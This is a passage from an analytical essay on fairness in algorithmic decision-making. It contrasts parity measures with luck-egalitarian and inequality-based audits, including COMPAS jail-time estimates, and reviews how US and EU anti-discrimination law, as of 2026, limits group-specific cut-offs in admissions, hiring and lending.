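Fazelpour and Lipton criticise fairness research for a habit they trace to "ideal theory" in political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a just society and then measure how far the real one departs from it. Researchers do the same on a small scale when they choose a parity that would hold in a fair world and adjust a model until it satisfies that parity. In doing so, they leave out how the existing disparity arose, who is responsible for it and what the adjustment will do.

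At American universities, for example, the gap between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and Black students both violate statistical parity. East Asian students are well represented despite past discrimination, while discrimination helps to explain why Black students are not. Measuring only the size of the gap would lead to the same remedy in both cases.

Luck egalitarianism takes better account of the causes of disadvantage than most ideals do, because its judgments depend on them, but it is no better at assigning responsibility. If someone misses out on a job because they went to a bad school, Fazelpour and Lipton ask how much of the result reflects discrimination by the education system and how much reflects discrimination by the employer. Even a perfect estimate of the points the applicant lost through luck would not answer this question. Fazelpour and Lipton also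 worry that a company can use a parity measure as a certificate of fairness and stop asking about its own responsibility.

Fazelpour and colleagues propose judging the whole path along which a society changes instead of its end state. Suppose that 1,000 children in each generation start life in group A. One reform would cut that number to 500 and then achieve nothing more. Another would cut it to 900 in the first generation, then 700, then 300, then zero. Over three generations, 1,500 children would start life in group A under the quick reform and 1,900 under the slow one. Over four generations, the totals would be 2,000 and 1,900. Which reform is better depends on how one weighs harm to people alive now against benefits to people born later, and Fazelpour and colleagues don't offer a general answer.

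They also prefer reforms that work under many conditions to those that need everything to go right. If the slow reform fails whenever a tenth of employers refuse to cooperate, that counts against it morally as well as practically. A policy that does somewhat worse in the short term can still be worthwhile if it teaches people how to do better later, as a clinical trial does.

This is sound advice for a government, but a college can follow only part of it. It can try its cut-offs for a few years, see how students do, and revise them. It cannot be held to the whole path, because most of it depends on others.

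### Measuring the effect on inequality

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, would judge an algorithm by its effect on inequality in the whole population. They object that the usual fairness measures allow any inequality justified by "merit", leave out inequality within groups, and cover only the algorithm's own decisions.

Judging a decision on its own can mislead, as a small example shows. Job applicants are either advantaged or disadvantaged, and either productive or unproductive, with all four combinations equally common. A job is worth 1 unit to anyone, and advantaged people already have 1 unit. The employer can see who is productive. At first it receives a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged people, so it hires all of them, but later the subsidy ends.

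| | Total with the subsidy | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |

With the subsidy, only half of the disadvantaged workers hired are productive, compared with all of the advantaged ones, so the hiring rule fails predictive value parity. Without the subsidy, the rule passes, but the variance of people's totals, a measure of inequality, rises from 0.19 to 0.5. A luck egalitarian would want to know why some people are unproductive before condemning the increase, since variance includes inequality from both choice and luck.

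Kasy and Abebe also applied their approach to COMPAS. They estimated how risk scores affect time in jail and compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. In one, every Black defendant's score was a point lower and every white defendant's was a point higher. In the other, everyone who went on to reoffend had the top score and everyone else had the bottom score.

| | Gap in reoffending among those scored above 4 | Black–white gap in average jail time | Range of the middle half of jail times |
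|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 12 points | 12.2 days | 23.8 days |
| Actual scores | 4 points | 23.5 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | None | 23.0 days | 59.9 days |

The adjustment by race made predictive value parity worse and nearly halved the racial gap in jail time, which is good evidence that the two aims can conflict. The result for perfect prediction is weaker. Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between the races rises at each step, but their figures show almost no change at the last one. The wide spread of jail times is also partly due to giving everybody an extreme score. All the estimates assume that scores are effectively random among defendants with the same recorded features, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

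For auditors, they turn the approach into a formula:

change in inequality ≈ α × average of [Δw(x) × n(x)]

Here Δw(x) is how much a new rule changes the chance of a favourable decision for someone with features x, and n(x) is the effect of such a decision on the chosen measure of inequality. The average covers the people the algorithm decides about, and α is their share of the population. If the university's 2,000 applicants are among 100,000 young people in the region, α is 0.02. A new rule with an average effect of 5 points among applicants would change inequality in the region by only 0.1 points, which shows how little one institution can do.

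The audit can use almost any measure of inequality, including the gap in average outcomes between people from good and bad schools. A luck egalitarian could therefore use the audit as an *ex ante* test of each type's prospects.

Kasy and Abebe also work backwards from a rule to the relative value it implicitly gives different people. If the university wants graduates, cut-offs of 64 and 84 imply the same ratio as in Heidari and Kleinberg's model, with a graduate from group A counting about 1.31 times as much as one from group B. The common cut-off implies that they count equally. Publishing this ratio would at least show applicants the weighting the university had chosen on their behalf.

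### A luck egalitarian rule for a sequence

A rule that applied luck egalitarianism across many decisions would need an account for each person, recording bad luck to date, the results of responsible choices, and the corrections that other institutions had already made. In the simplest version,

corrected score = actual score + L − C

where L is the number of points a person has lost through bad luck and C is the number that earlier corrections have restored to the score. Points lost through choice stay lost.

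For example, an applicant would have scored 90 with ordinary luck and full effort. She lost 20 points to a bad school and 10 to her mother's illness, regained 12 through tutoring, and lost 6 by choosing to study less, so she scored 66. L − C is 30 − 12 = 18, which brings her corrected score to 84, or 90 less the 6 points she chose to give up. The same kind of record would have prevented the double correction. If the exam board's 20-point adjustment had been on record, the university would have used a single cut-off of 84 on the adjusted scores and admitted 400 from each group.

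The rule can be written down, but its values are much harder to determine. If the bad school also made studying less worthwhile, someone has to decide whether the 6 points belong in L. Some corrections, such as a university place or a grant, are not made in points and may or may not help with the next test. Every later decision also has to be counted, including rejections due to luck, such as Jason's from Oxford. The calculation has to start again for each child, because the parents' choices are luck for the child.

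Existing long-term methods each supply part of this. Roemer and Ünveren's model follows circumstances from one generation to the next, and Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi's simulation tracks effort. The method for enforcing delayed-impact guarantees comes closest to something a lender could use, because it uses earlier applicants' records. But it controls a later outcome without distinguishing whether luck or choice produced it. None of these methods records one person's luck, choices and past corrections.

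A lender could not keep such an account by itself. It would need school, health and tax records, and reports from every other institution that had made a correction. To estimate the effects of its loans, it would also have to vary at random who gets them, refusing some people it would normally accept or accepting some it would normally refuse. Bakker and colleagues' linked records show that a state can assemble much of the data for research. Using such records to decide individual cases would be far more intrusive, and Anderson's objection to officials judging people's lives would fully apply.

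A more realistic division would have the state estimate disadvantages for large groups, such as the pupils of a particular school, and pay for most of the repair. Lenders and colleges could then be required only to disclose any correction they make, check what happens to the people they accept, and avoid adding to a known injustice when they can do so at reasonable cost. This division would leave out the applicant whose mother was ill, unless she chose to explain her circumstances. It also fails if the state doesn't do its part. The college then has a stronger reason to act, because its correction may be the only one the applicants get.

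### What American law allows

Whether a university may use cut-offs of 64 and 84 depends on what defines the groups. If the groups are races, American law forbids it. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's addition of 20 points, on a 150-point scale, for applicants from under-represented minorities. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it went further and ruled against programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered race as one factor among many. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it is relevant to their character or what they can contribute as an individual.

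The law is much less restrictive when the groups are schools. Since the late 1990s, Texas has guaranteed places at public universities to students near the top of their high school class, which is close to Roemer's rank rule with each school as a type. Luck egalitarians who object to bad schooling can therefore pursue their aim more directly than people who want equal rates of admission by race. But the motive can matter. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned institutions that receive federal money against using neutral criteria, such as location, as substitutes for race.

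Removing race or sex from a model while still requiring equal rates has its own problems. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment that used real applications to a computer science graduate programme. The model could not use gender directly, so it favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women. Women who applied in subfields dominated by men lost out, though women were most needed there.

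Employers have less freedom than universities had before 2023. Since 1991, federal law has prohibited them from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also allows claims of "disparate impact", in which a neutral practice excludes one group disproportionately and the employer cannot show that the business needs it. Hellman thinks such claims fit the duty she proposes well, because an employer must give a good reason before it adds to an earlier injustice.

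Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. In *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined them. Workers can still bring their own suits under the employment statute.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination but allows "special purpose credit programs", which offer credit to groups that lenders have underserved. These programs come closest to a lawful correction for past disadvantage, but federal agencies have withdrawn support for them during 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2020 advisory opinion on them in June (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). In August, seven agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging them (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit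 guidance*).

The Bureau has also removed or narrowed three long-standing protections in the regulation that implements the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some states are moving the other way. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported in September that California's legislators had passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing. A national lender may therefore face different expectations for the same model in different states.

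### What European law allows

European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It also permits limited "positive action" for disadvantaged groups. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave professorships to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified rivals. Hiring with a cut-off of 64 for one sex and 84 for the other would meet the same objection.

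The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most systems for credit scoring, university admissions and hiring as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for bias, and under strict conditions they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct that bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act does not require a developer to equalize any particular measure of fairness or to find out which of an applicant's disadvantages came from luck.
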